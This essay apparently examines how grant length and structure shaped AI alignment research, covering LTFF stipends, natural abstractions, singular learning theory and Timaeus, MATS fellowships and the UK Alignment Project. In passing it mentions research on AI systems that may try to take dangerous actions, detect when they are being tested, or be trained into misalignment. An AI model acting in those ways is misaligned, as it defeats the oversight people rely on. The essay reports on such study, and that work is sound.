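AI coding agents have made the simplest kind of check, reproducing a paper's results from its published code and data, much easier. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University introduced CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can do this for 90 papers. The best agent completed about a fifth of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared the benchmark solved.

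Rerunning the original code catches software errors and missing files, but it would not have revealed that steering backfires on nearly half the questions in some datasets. To find that, Tan and colleagues had to suspect that the averages were misleading and design a test to measure steering's effect on each question separately. An agent can now do much of the programming for such a study, so a three-month grant should pay for a more ambitious check than it did in 2023. But agents also make new results easier to produce, and if funders reward only new results, researchers may use the time they save to produce more of them.

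### When careful work loses

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled the effect of such rewards in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, 100 laboratories, none of which cheats or is deliberately careless, test hypotheses that are mostly false. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. Laboratories earn credit mainly by publishing positive results, and those with the most credit pass their methods on to new laboratories.

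A calculation with values like theirs shows why careful laboratories lose. Suppose that 10% of hypotheses are true and that a careful laboratory and a careless one both detect a true hypothesis 80% of the time. In the same period, the careful laboratory tests 625 hypotheses and the careless one tests 1,000.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 625 | 1,000 |
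| Chance that a false hypothesis looks true | 5% | 67% |
| Correct positive results | 50 | 80 |
| False positive results | 28 | 600 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many positive results, so more newcomers copy its methods. Smaldino and McElreath found that effort fell over time and false findings became more common. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication heavily penalized the original laboratory. Some careless laboratories avoided exposure by luck and ended up with the most credit.

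The model doesn't include grants, so it cannot show whether short ones make things worse. They plausibly could, because people who renew more often need results to show more often. But long grants would not remove the incentive if funders still counted positive results at the end. This fits the survey of US professors, in which neither longer nor larger grants had a detectable effect on how many prioritised accuracy.

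The simulation also assumes that the people who hand out credit cannot judge the quality of a study. The LTFF's managers read applicants' work and asked for references, so they could reward care, at least when they understood the subject. Much alignment research is also easier to check than a biology experiment because the models and code are public. As steering became popular, other researchers tested it more strictly and the original team withdrew its strongest claims, whereas in the simulation methods keep getting weaker.

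### Unpaid checking or faster criticism

Short grants may explain the gaps in this history, because they pay for a first result but not for writing it up or checking it. A researcher whose stipend ends in a month has little reason to spend five weeks on a paper, or to test whether the method in last month's post fails on half its inputs. This is consistent with what happened here, since the write-up took a second grant and a good deal of outside help, and people with university or nonprofit jobs did most of the checking.

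Defenders of forum publication can reply that the important criticism arrived before any journal could have sent the paper to reviewers, and that others could build on the work immediately. Formal review did not guarantee good tests either. Tan and colleagues criticized earlier work on steering, published or not, for ignoring how much the results varied between inputs.

The two explanations are compatible. Forum readers found a weakness quickly, but nobody was paid to investigate it. A longer stipend for Turner's team might have brought better comparisons sooner, but the team would still have been checking its own work. Funders could get more from a short grant for someone outside the team to test the result, awarded soon after a promising post and renewable whether or not the result holds up. A six-month grant of $40,000 would cost no more than the LTFF paid to have the posts rewritten as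 papers.

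## Two long theoretical agendas: natural abstractions and singular learning theory

Newcomers working on sparse autoencoders or activation steering could report results within weeks or months. Other alignment research needs years of mathematics before anyone can run a decisive experiment, and by Manso's argument, short grants should discourage this research most. But two such agendas began on small grants and lasted. John Wentworth has worked on natural abstractions since 2019, mostly as an independent researcher. Researchers who wanted to apply singular learning theory to alignment founded an organisation, Timaeus, in 2023.

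### Natural abstractions

People describe the air in a room with a few summary quantities, such as temperature, rather than the position of every molecule. A thermometer gives much the same reading in either half of the room. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many concepts are like temperature, in that they summarize the world so usefully that different learners, including people and AI systems, end up with the same ones.

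If he is right, a trained model probably has a concept of a person or a tree that matches ours, and researchers could look for it inside the model. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated two of Wentworth's grants, was also interested in Wentworth's bolder idea that some models might turn out aligned "by default" if models naturally share people's concepts.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later formalized the idea mathematically. They consider two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the two halves of the room.

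- A summary *mediates* between the parts if *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ to someone who already knows the summary.
- A summary is *redundant* if someone can work it out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone.

If Alice's summary *A* mediates and Bob's summary *B* is redundant, then *B* is a function of *A*, so anyone who knows *A* can calculate *B*.

The proof is short. Bob can calculate *B* from *X*₁ or from *X*₂, and the two results always agree. Once *A* is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so *B* has just one possible value given *A*.

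For example, Alice and Bob might both watch 2,000 tosses of a coin that comes up heads either 60% or 90% of the time. Either half of the tosses is enough to make the kind of coin practically certain, so the kind of coin is redundant. It also mediates, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second thousand tosses from the first. Alice may also write down the weather, but if her notes mediate, it must be possible to work out the kind of coin from them. If both learners' summaries mediate and are redundant, each learner can translate the other's summary into their own.

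The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the world. It doesn't show that a concept such as "harm" meets both conditions, or that a neural network stores such a concept in a form people can find.

### Wentworth's grants

Public lists include these awards to Wentworth.

| Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | Not given | A theory of abstraction |
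| April 2021 | $35,000 | Not given | Tools to test the hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months | General research |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year | Applications of natural abstractions |
| January 2024 | $200,000 | One year | Further research, with products as a source of feedback |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Not given | General support |

The grants add up to $753,000 over about six years, roughly what the LTFF paid out in an average month in 2022 and early 2023. The LTFF made four of them. According to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*, it recommended that a private donor fund the late 2021 grant because open-ended research might have gone beyond what a charity could fund. The most recent grant is listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which also recommends $230,000 for Lorell.

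Wentworth won the first grant because other researchers thought well of him. Habryka (2019) cites strong testimonials from alignment researchers and the serious discussion that Wentworth's forum posts had attracted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, were also excited about research directions he had proposed at its summer programme. By the next grant he had a track record, and four of the six managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave it the maximum score, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Hubinger wrote there that he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not found the current project exciting, because people who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow their own ideas.

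This comes close to Manso's advice to tolerate failure, and it suits a theorist who may have few results after a year. But it was one manager's attitude, not a commitment. Wentworth still had to apply each time, and the fund's threshold rose sharply between his 2022 and 2024 grants. The 2022 grant covered a year, but the LTFF didn't make the next one until 16 months later. Savings or funders outside these lists may have covered the gap.

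Few other people have worked on the agenda full time. The LTFF paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth, who also mentored newcomers through MATS. Lorell became Wentworth's main collaborator.

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique on the Alignment Forum, the most thorough outside check of Wentworth's work. By then Wentworth had proved, among other things, that information survives a very long chain of steps only if the steps conserve it almost perfectly. The three wrote out his claims and proofs more carefully and found large gaps. The theorems covered infinite limits, while the arguments about alignment depended on finite and approximate cases. Several central claims had no proof, there were few experiments, and Wentworth had engaged little with related academic work.

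Wentworth and Lorell answered part of this in a 2025 paper on natural latents, their name for summaries that meet both conditions. They proved that the translation result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. The proof came about six years after the first grant, and a funder who had demanded a usable theorem within a year would have dropped the project.

The evidence from real models is thinner, and some of it comes from people outside the agenda. In 2024, four researchers at MIT reported that image models and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. That fits the hypothesis, but the models could also converge simply because they are trained on similar human-made data. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have shown that the concepts inside a large language model meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. The theory has improved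 since 2019 but still lacks a decisive test.

### Singular learning theory

A neural network's *loss* measures how badly it predicts its training data. The loss forms a landscape in which each location is one setting of the network's weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the network downhill. In classical statistics the lowest point usually lies at the bottom of a bowl, but in a neural network many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the low ground forms valleys that can cross or come to a point. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, describes how the shape of this low ground affects what a model learns.

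The main quantity in singular learning theory is the *learning coefficient*, λ. For small ε, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With two weights, a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂² makes a bowl, and λ is 1. A loss of *w*₁² makes a valley, because *w*₂ has no effect, and λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides this volume by 100 for the bowl but only by 10 for the valley. A lower λ therefore means that more weight settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

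Watanabe proved a formula for how a learner trades accuracy against simplicity. After *n* training examples, it favours the type of solution with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average loss per example. In an invented case, solution A is simple but less accurate, with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2. Solution B is more accurate but complex, with a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 10.

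| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | What the learner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 6,500 | 667.6 | 672.8 | A, by about 190 to one |
| 8,000 | 818.0 | 809.9 | B, by about 3,300 to one |

The preference flips at about 7,100 examples. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a *phase transition*. *Developmental interpretability*, the research agenda Timaeus took up, starts from the idea that a network's important structures form in such transitions. If so, researchers who monitor λ during training could notice when a model is acquiring a dangerous ability and examine the model then, instead of reverse-engineering it after training.

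The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible settings of the weights at once, whereas engineers train real networks by starting from one setting and adjusting it in small steps. This difference led to a dispute in the comments on Timaeus's launch announcement. One commenter asked whether anyone had shown true phase transitions in realistic networks, since a sudden drop in loss can have other causes. A researcher on the agenda answered that the theory links the two kinds of learning, and that a Bayesian transition should underlie a sudden change in training if the later solution has the higher λ. He conceded that nobody had yet established this outside toy models. The founders of Timaeus said the strongest criticism they knew was that it is uncertain how common transitions are.

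Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made a deeper objection in 2023. He argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they have not seen. In his view, it shows that a network tends towards solutions that are simple for that network, but not why those solutions should also be right about the world. The agenda could still be worthwhile if he is right, because a tool that detects changes during training may be useful without explaining generalisation.

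Timaeus first tested its ideas on small models. To estimate λ, researchers make many small random changes to a trained network's weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. After four months, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, which it began to call "developmental stages", a term from biology. It no longer expected all structure to form in the transitions that the theory defines, but it thought enough would for the approach to work.

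In a review of 2024, the team reported that it had confirmed key predictions of the theory in a series of papers and could now apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. The review appears on the forum page of Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who set out the original agenda. In *38.2*, an episode of a podcast that the LTFF had helped to fund, Filan (2024) interviewed Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, about a refined version of λ that the team had used to find a new circuit, a group of components that work together, in language models.

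Most of these tests came from people committed to the agenda. An early exception was a forum post on networks that learn clock arithmetic, by Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky, who also worked on steering. The team regarded the post as evidence for a Bayesian transition. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the area has the equivalent of 10 to 50 people working full time, compared with 50 to 100 for sparse autoencoders.

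### From stipends to Timaeus

Several people connected with Timaeus had stipends before or while they worked on the agenda.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-founder | $30,000 | Independent research on self-reference, using abstract mathematics |
| February 2023 | Liam Carroll, later a co-author | $8,000 | Six weeks of writing to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists |
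| August 2023 | Timaeus's founders | $143,000 | A six-month test of developmental interpretability |
| October 2023 | Zachary Furman, a research assistant | $40,000 | Six months in Murfet's group |

The purpose given for Gietelink Oldenziel's grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) list had nothing to do with singular learning theory. The fund could not have known that he would help start an organisation on another subject four years later. Carroll's grant was closer to consolidation, since he was explaining existing mathematics to people who could use it. He later co-wrote one of the main papers on developmental stages.

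The $143,000 came through Manifund, which gives trusted individuals budgets to grant as they see fit. Four of these individuals contributed, including Hubinger, who had already backed Wentworth. The founders promised to find out within six months whether their agenda was viable. A short grant was workable for this long agenda because the first stage had a clear question that they could answer in six months.

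After becoming an organisation, Timaeus had staff to pay, but at first its funding lasted no longer than a typical LTFF stipend. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the founders sought to extend their funding from six months to about a year. They asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680, about 12%.

Timaeus said it went straight to the last of the four projects, on evaluating models by understanding their internal structure, partly because its proposal was not fully funded and partly because other research had opened up new possibilities. It worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. According to *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the team never published that project, although the work fed into a later paper. Grants from the institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing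 Fund kept the organisation going in the meantime.

An independent researcher who received 12% of what they had asked for would probably have had to look for a job, but Timaeus could combine money from several funders, each with its own reasons for supporting the work. Of the $276,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, $206,000 was conditional on other donors contributing too. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which has what Manifund describes as Coefficient Giving's largest ever grant for AI safety.

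Two other organisations have founders who once held LTFF stipends. Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 for research in February 2022, and $50,000 that May to try out ways of getting promising people into AI safety sooner. Both grants paid for his own projects, and he went on to head Apollo Research. Jeffrey Ladish received $98,000 in July 2023 for a six-month stipend and the costs of starting Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers and the public. Two years later the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade, most of it as a promise to match other donations. Either man might have founded something without the LTFF, so these cases show only that a stipend can lead to an organisation.

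### Independence and the drift to easy problems

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth argues that independent research suits alignment mainly because the field has no *paradigm*, the shared concepts and methods that scientists in a mature field use to judge which questions are good. He compares alignment to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. A field in that state needs people with new ways of framing its problems. Someone who joins an established group will probably adopt the group's framing, whereas an independent researcher has to find their own.

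Wentworth admits that without shared concepts, independent researchers must spend much of their time explaining what they are doing and why. They may also be less original than they think. He quotes Adam Shimi, another LTFF grantee, who observed that most people who look for an untried direction pick the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

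The LTFF's managers were less enthusiastic about independence. Adam Gleave wrote in 2021 that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He supported funding Shimi for a year partly because Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week and Shimi wanted to work at an organisation eventually. Another manager, considering a third grant for the forecasting researcher Tegan McCaslin, worried most that long-term independent researchers can lose touch with a field's real concerns and produce little of value. They also get less feedback, and good work may go unnoticed because no organisation shares it. The manager recommended sharing unfinished work more widely.

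By December 2024 Wentworth was much more pessimistic about the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*, he argued that most researchers had drifted to easier problems that would not solve alignment, like a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, a researcher who has no idea how to start on a central problem turns to something more manageable. That work produces results, which bring money and attention, and newcomers then learn from the people who have both, so the field can change without anyone intending it. Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who would be better equipped to take on the hard parts.

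Short grants should strengthen this drift, since they reward whatever produces results soonest. But the crowding around sparse autoencoders shows that salaried researchers drift too, so longer grants would only partly solve the problem. If newcomers cannot make progress on the hard problems at all, more time won't help them.

The most serious reply to Wentworth is that outsiders can't easily tell a researcher who is patiently working on the hard part from one whose work has lost contact with reality. Results are an imperfect test, but a field without them has to rely on reputation, as Habryka did with Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory. A fund that supported many such agendas on trust would probably pay for some worthless ones without finding out for years.

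Easy problems can also lead to hard ones. Timaeus began with toy models, where it could check the theory, and later moved to models with billions of parameters. Someone who saw only the first papers might have accused the team of choosing problems because they were easy. Wentworth has a reasonable answer, which is that Timaeus chose its toy models to test an ambitious theory, while many researchers pick an easy problem first and justify it later. But outsiders may be unable to tell the two approaches apart for a long time.

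Researchers also disagree about which problems are central. If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a fairly reliable way to monitor them could be worth more than a theory that arrives too late. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both moved in this direction. Wentworth also came to want quicker feedback, and his 2024 grant was partly for building products based on his theory so he could learn from whether they worked.

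### What renewal allowed and what an organisation added

Because his grants were repeatedly renewed, Wentworth could keep working on one question, improving his proofs in response to criticism, without managing anyone. His grants became longer and larger as his record grew. This is roughly what supporters of long grants want for established researchers, though he had to apply for each grant separately. The arrangement worked because a few grantmakers trusted his judgement, but it made the agenda depend heavily on one person. If he had stopped in 2022, it is hard to see who would have answered the critique that came a year later.

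Timaeus divided the work between Murfet's group, which supplied the mathematics, and others who wrote the software and ran experiments on large models. The software and experiments took more engineering than one theorist could easily have done alone. New people could join by taking a job instead of inventing their own agenda, and by 2025 Timaeus had a director of engineering and was giving job candidates a paid four-hour test. But the founders had to raise money for salaries, and their funders had more influence over which project came next.

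The two agendas also differed in how much of the theory existed before the small grants. Watanabe had developed singular learning theory over many years as an academic, and Murfet had a university post when he connected it to alignment. The grants paid for applying a mature theory after salaried academics had done the slowest part. Wentworth had to develop much of his theory while living on stipends, so his case is the stronger evidence that small grants can support long theoretical work. Timaeus's results are less informative about whether stipends could have paid for the theory itself.

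### The agendas that stopped

Both agendas attracted attention because they survived. Abandoned agendas leave few traces, since researchers who take other jobs seldom write about it and funds rarely publish rejections. One exception is Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), which describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan.

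Möhn spent a year as a research student, then worked part time while he built software to impress organisations he hoped would hire him. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his full-time work between January 2019 and January 2020, at about $5,000 a month. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and another fund, and both turned him down. The AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself from March to May.

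Möhn thought his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not got to know people who could vouch for him, partly because he lived so far from other researchers. He did not blame the funders or the length of his funding. He wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, and that two years of studying the basics of machine learning would have made him much faster later. In a note he added that December, he also regretted jumping between projects, because each time he had to start from scratch.

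This fits the idea that pressure for early results discourages groundwork, but Möhn felt that pressure before he had any grant. It came from wanting a job or funding, so a longer grant would not have relieved it. His regret about switching projects also complicates the case for exploration. Changing direction is useful when each attempt teaches a researcher something that helps with the next, and Möhn felt his hadn't.

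He later returned to the field to support other researchers rather than do research himself. His profile beside the forum copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now points to projects that "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, an organisation that handles money and administration for projects without their own legal charity. Timaeus was one of its early clients.

Neither one account nor two successes can show what usually happens, because the successes would look the same however many other agendas had failed. Wentworth received five more awards after his first. If each of those awards had an independent 80% chance, about a third of agendas would get that far, so we would expect two survivors from about six starts. With a 60% chance, only 8% would survive, and it would take about 26 starts to produce two.

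To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to start with everyone funded at the same time, and the LTFF's November 2019 round would be a good choice. In that round, the LTFF paid five individuals to do AI safety research or move into it, including Wentworth and one other person working on the theory of agents. We would learn more about short grants by finding out what happened to all five, and whether those who stopped had run out of money, ideas or interest, than from another history of Wentworth, the one who became well known.

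## Who chooses the problem: the MATS fellowship and the UK Alignment Project

Researchers on LTFF stipends usually had six months or less and chose their own topics, so the fund's history cannot show which condition shaped the work. Two other programmes combine these conditions differently. The MATS fellowship is just as short, at least at first, but a mentor usually sets or approves the topic. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes much larger grants and publishes the problems it wants people to work on.

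| | LTFF stipends, 2023–24 | MATS fellowships, 2026–27 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually six months or less | 10–12 weeks, often with 6–12 months more | Varies by project; one grant lasts two years |
| Money | Median of $40,000 for six months | $5,000–6,400 a month, plus housing, food and computing | £50,000 to £1m |
| Source of the topic | The applicant | Usually a mentor's agenda | The applicant, often in answer to the funder's questions |
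| Colleagues | Whoever the researcher can find | A mentor and about 100 other fellows | Usually a university or nonprofit team |

### Ten weeks with a mentor

MATS brings researchers, many of them new to AI safety, to Berkeley or London for full-time work. It began running three cohorts a year in 2026, and the latest finished on 4 December. According to MATS, fellows in that cohort received $5,000 a month, plus up to $8,000 a month for computing. The next two cohorts will last 12 weeks and pay $6,400 a month.

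About 2,200 people applied to the MATS fellowship for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly 20-fold in three years.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, almost exactly the LTFF's median for a six-month stipend. A donor could therefore pay for a fellow to spend about three months with a mentor, an office, housing and computing power, or for someone to work for six months with few of those things.

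### Topics follow mentors

Fellows join a "stream" that one or more mentors lead. The mentors work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research, METR and UK AISI itself, MATS told applicants for summer 2026. How much say a fellow has over the topic depends on the stream, as MATS's descriptions for autumn 2026 show:

- Anthropic's mentors pitched projects at the start. Fellows could also pitch their own, and had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences.
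- Mentors in a stream on cybersecurity tests assigned the direction and left fellows to decide how to pursue it.
- At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, mentor and fellow agreed on a project that suited both the centre's goals and the fellow's interests.
- One biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to choose, subject to his agreement.

Applicants choose which streams to apply to, but only from agendas MATS has already accepted. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, company safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers rated the mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It calls this arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisers pick mentors, mentors pick fellows, and fellows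 often pick the specific project.

The people at the top of this chain can change what newcomers work on. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant. A year later, it accepted a relatively small share of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, and a relatively large share of those who worked on oversight or evaluations (tests of what models can do or tend to do). The LTFF's managers had also raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability in early 2024, so two important routes into the field became less open to interpretability within about a year. One reader complained that outsiders could not judge MATS's process without knowing who the advisers were, and MATS later named some of them.

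Mentors also make it easier for fellows with short funding to work on long-term problems. A mentor with a secure job can give a fellow a ten-week piece of an agenda that will take years. For example, the Alignment Research Center's fellows contribute to a mathematical account of how neural networks behave, which is far more than any of them could attempt in one cohort. If a fellow's piece fails, the agenda continues, and the mentor can vouch that the fellow did the work well. An independent researcher with the same ten weeks has to find the problem, justify it and show progress alone.

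The drawback is that fellows are less likely to work on something no mentor already believes in. Many mentors work for the companies whose models they study, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of MATS. Mentors disagree with one another, so the fellowship still covers a wider range of research than a single research group would. University supervisors influence their students too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, what kept them from doing studies with human participants. Lack of time, money and participants mattered most, but many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions.

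### From small grants to a built-in extension

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper, so MATS has long offered promising fellows an extension. An older version of MATS's *Program Overview* lists the extension as about four months long. Fellows often paid for extensions of three to six months with separate small grants, which may be one reason four months was the second most common stipend length in the LTFF's 2023–24 lists.

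Alumni seem to have become less dependent on outside grants since then. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey in which 18 of the 20 respondents from the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts had received funding after MATS, compared with 9 of the 30 from winter 2024–25. The earlier cohorts had more time to win grants, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months and pays $7,680 a month, with another $8,000 a month for computing. It usually begins about two weeks after the main programme. MATS has reported both that about 75% of fellows continue and that over 80% do. It has also reported accepting roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension. Even if only 75% continue, most of the research time MATS supports falls in the extension, which accounts for about 62% of the total if those fellows add six months to the 12-week programme and about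 76% if they add a year.

MATS decides on extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, in which neither the fellow nor the reviewer knows who the other is. Mentors are the kind of knowledgeable reviewer Ricón had in mind. A mentor who has met the fellow every week knows why an experiment failed, while a grantmaker with a two-page application may not. But the mentor may prefer fellows who advance the mentor's own agenda.

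MATS expects fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy by the time they reach the extension. A fellow who gets an extension can have eight to fifteen months of funding with only one review, which is longer than nearly all the LTFF's stipends last. But the review comes after at most three months, so a fellow who wants to leave the mentor's topic for a slower project still has reason to wait until the review is over.

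### What alumni do next

The most detailed public survey of MATS alumni dates from 2024 and covers the first four cohorts, which ended in summer 2023. MATS received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

These figures could be misleading if people who had left the field were less likely to answer. The share of alumni in alignment research could have been anywhere from 36%, if every non-respondent had left, to 90%, if every one had stayed. MATS most recently reported that 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside dataset, covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but it is also incomplete because it includes only those who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn.

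In 2024, nearly three in ten respondents had gone from a mentored programme to working without an employer. One of them had tried living on short grants and now found it "too stressful". Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the people they met through MATS had made a great difference. A longer grant would help the first person, but it might do little about the second person's loneliness.

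The survey suggests that being around other researchers mattered a great deal to alumni. 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part, or a significant part, of what they got out of MATS, and 72% said the same of mentorship. About 30% said they would have come without a stipend. These alumni had chosen a sociable, mentored programme, so people who prefer to work alone might answer differently. Kidd has described the alternative to MATS for most newcomers as applying for funding, moving to a city with other researchers and hoping that a mentor answers their emails.

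The publication figures are harder to interpret. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, and 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. But they could not know what they would otherwise have done, and MATS had picked them because they looked promising. A better test of what MATS adds would compare the lowest-ranked fellows with applicants who just missed a place, such as those who never got in from the summer 2026 waiting list of about 63 people.

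### Problems published by the funder

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15m. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving had funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By February 2026 the Alignment Project's funding had grown to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences.

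UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers saw the full proposals, so the funder also influenced projects after applicants had proposed them.

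Alignment Project grants have no standard length. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that the funding package depends partly on the project's length and on whether the applicant is an academic team, a start-up or an independent researcher. One grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, to work full time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. That is about four times as long as a typical LTFF grant lasted.

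The published agenda starts from two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* breaks these down into questions for particular disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most experimental. A mathematician or an economist can go straight to the relevant part without first learning the vocabulary of alignment research, whereas LTFF applicants usually had to prove first that they understood the field.

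The list is a guide, and UK AISI also invited proposals on other problems that addressed the two challenges. It wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda has many questions about scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems on work too difficult for them to check directly) and debate (in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge). UK AISI attributes this to its teams' and collaborators' research, and warns readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance. Applicants could easily do so anyway, since a detailed question is easier to answer.

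### Different topics, different people

Interpretability accounted for about half of the LTFF's technical stipends in 2023–24. The Alignment Project's publicised winners look very different:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow.
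- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.
- Another Stanford team is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and a third is studying what data AI systems need to reflect people's honest preferences.

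Most of this work would be hard to do on a six-month stipend. But UK AISI picked some of these examples to show the range of its portfolio, and universities publicised others, so they cannot be used to estimate how the 60 grants divide by topic. The periods also differ. By 2026 funders were less enthusiastic about interpretability, so a small fund might also have chosen other topics.

Even a full count would not show the effect of longer grants. The Alignment Project attracted professors who already had salaries and often tenure, and in Myers and Tham's survey it was tenured professors who became more willing to take risks when a grant was longer. The project also called for different work than MATS did. If the same economists had received six months of funding for the same questions, they might have started the work and continued it on their university salaries.

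UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so a two-year project has more than a year left to produce results. The institute said then that applications for another round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Researchers who spent the spring preparing proposals will probably have no round to submit them to this year, though the institute expects to fund more academic research in other ways.

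### Should young researchers get years of money and no topic?

Some alignment researchers want funders to give talented young people stipends of one to three years with no set topic and little evaluation, which neither programme does. They think existing approaches are unlikely to solve the core problems of aligning very capable AI, so the field needs new ideas, and applicants cannot write a detailed plan for an idea nobody has had yet. These researchers also think journals, conferences and professors cannot reliably judge progress, because no academic discipline has formed around these problems. They want funders to tell recipients explicitly that impressing academics is not the goal.

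Sceptics reply that money and time are not enough. One of them, who had a Manifund budget to give away, doubted that even a much larger budget would be best spent on open-ended stipends for people who lacked mentors, useful feedback, research support and access to leading models. A doctorate might be better, because it offers three to five years of fairly secure pay, a supervisor who gains from the student's success, and practice in explaining results to other researchers. A student with a hands-off supervisor also has time to try two or more ambitious agendas.

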